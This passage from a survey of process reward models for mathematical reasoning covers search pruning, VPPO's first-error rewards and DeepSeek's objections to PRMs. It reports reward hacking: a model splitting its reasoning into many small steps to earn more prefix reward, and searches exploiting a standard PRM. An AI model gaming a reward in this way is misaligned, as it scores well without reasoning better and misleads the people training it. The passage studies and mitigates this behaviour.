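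| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 8.7 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% | 2.7 times |

Rejecting after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in every row, by up to 6.6 points. Waiting for 128 tokens mostly removed the loss for Llama and raised accuracy for Qwen. The gain is puzzling because early rejection should at best match the ordinary search if the early score only approximates the later one. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection lets the search explore more approaches, which is possible, but they did not isolate this effect.

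Pruning becomes riskier as traces get longer. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that a search succeeds only if it keeps a viable prefix at every step. If the chance of losing the last viable prefix is at least δ at each of n steps, the search fails with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

With δ = 2% and 50 steps, that is 64%. The compounding formula applies again, but here its no-repair assumption holds because a search can't recover a prefix it has deleted.

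Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM on long reasoning traces. They attribute this to step quality, which either rises and then falls or falls from the start. They therefore stop the search near the peak, which they detect by comparing each PRM score with nearby scores. For example, if nearby scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.70 is two standard deviations below average. This rule did better than both the full search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks. PRM scores may fall because the steps get worse or because the PRM becomes less reliable on long traces, but stopping the search would make sense in either case.

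*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) prunes parallel traces by using the model's hidden states to score them step by step and dropping the weak ones during generation. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it had higher average accuracy than the other methods compared and took much less time. This result is more encouraging for hidden states than those from probes that read only the first few tokens, because recognising a problem's difficulty doesn't help to rank attempts at it.

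### Rewarding the part before the first error

Judging a prefix can also help after the trace has ended. Training with final-answer rewards penalizes every step of a failed trace, including the correct ones. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a PRM to examine 3,000 failed traces and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the steps before the first error made up 34% of the trace.

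One test of whether these openings were worth keeping sampled 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. For eight of the problems, all 32 attempts failed, but at least one opening from those failures led to a right answer when the model continued it 32 times. The unequal number of tries weakens this evidence, because continuing 32 openings 32 times each gives up to 1,024 chances at a right answer, compared with 32 for the original attempts.

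Their training method, VPPO, uses the PRM only to find the first error in a failed trace. A trace with a right answer gets a reward of 1. In a failed trace, the opening before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. Training subtracts the average reward over all attempts at the problem from each part's reward. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and the opening makes up 40% of each failed trace. Each failed trace averages 0.2, so the average over the four attempts is (1 + 0.6)/4, or 0.4. The successful trace then gets a signal of +0.6, the openings of the failed traces get +0.1, and the rest of each gets −0.4. If all four attempts fail, the openings get +0.3 and the rest gets −0.2, whereas final-answer rewards would give no signal.

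The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answer and average PRM score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

All three rows use the same training problems. Compared with rewarding final answers alone, adding the PRM's average score to the reward made every model worse, while using the PRM only to locate errors improved every model by 1.4 to 1.9 points. One likely reason is that VPPO needs only the position of an error, which is what benchmarks such as ProcessBench test. Liu and colleagues used ProcessBench to choose the PRM's threshold.

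In the first version of VPPO, text before the first error earned a reward, and the model learned to exploit this by splitting its reasoning into many small steps so that more text came before the error. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by withholding the reward from the last part of that text, where the extra steps tended to appear.

### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs early in developing its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model learns to score well without reasoning better, and fixing this requires retraining the PRM. DeepSeek also abandoned a tree search because the value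 model meant to guide it, a kind of prefix scorer, was hard to train.

Later work has mostly worked around the problem of defining steps. *StepWiser* teaches the model to mark its own steps, and the Prefix Utility Model scores prefixes at fixed fractions of a solution. VPPO has the model number its steps, but the splitting trick shows that a model can easily exploit a step definition it controls.

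Verifiers have become much better at judging steps in tidy mathematical solutions, though the best results come from critics that read the whole solution. There is much less evidence of progress on long exploratory traces and outside mathematics, the two areas where DeepSeek's complaint was strongest.

DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking has held up well, although hacking has not proved inevitable. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy collapsed when a standard PRM supplied the reward, but not when the Prefix Utility Model did. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes methods that reduce hacking by updating the PRM during training without step labels, but these methods require retraining, which was DeepSeek's other complaint.

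None of these studies trained a model on the scale of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, so a scorer that works in a short run with a small model could still fail in a longer one. A monitor that only raises alarms is less exposed to this problem, because the model being monitored doesn't learn from its output. But a wide search can exploit a scorer even when the model doesn't change, as happened with the standard PRM.
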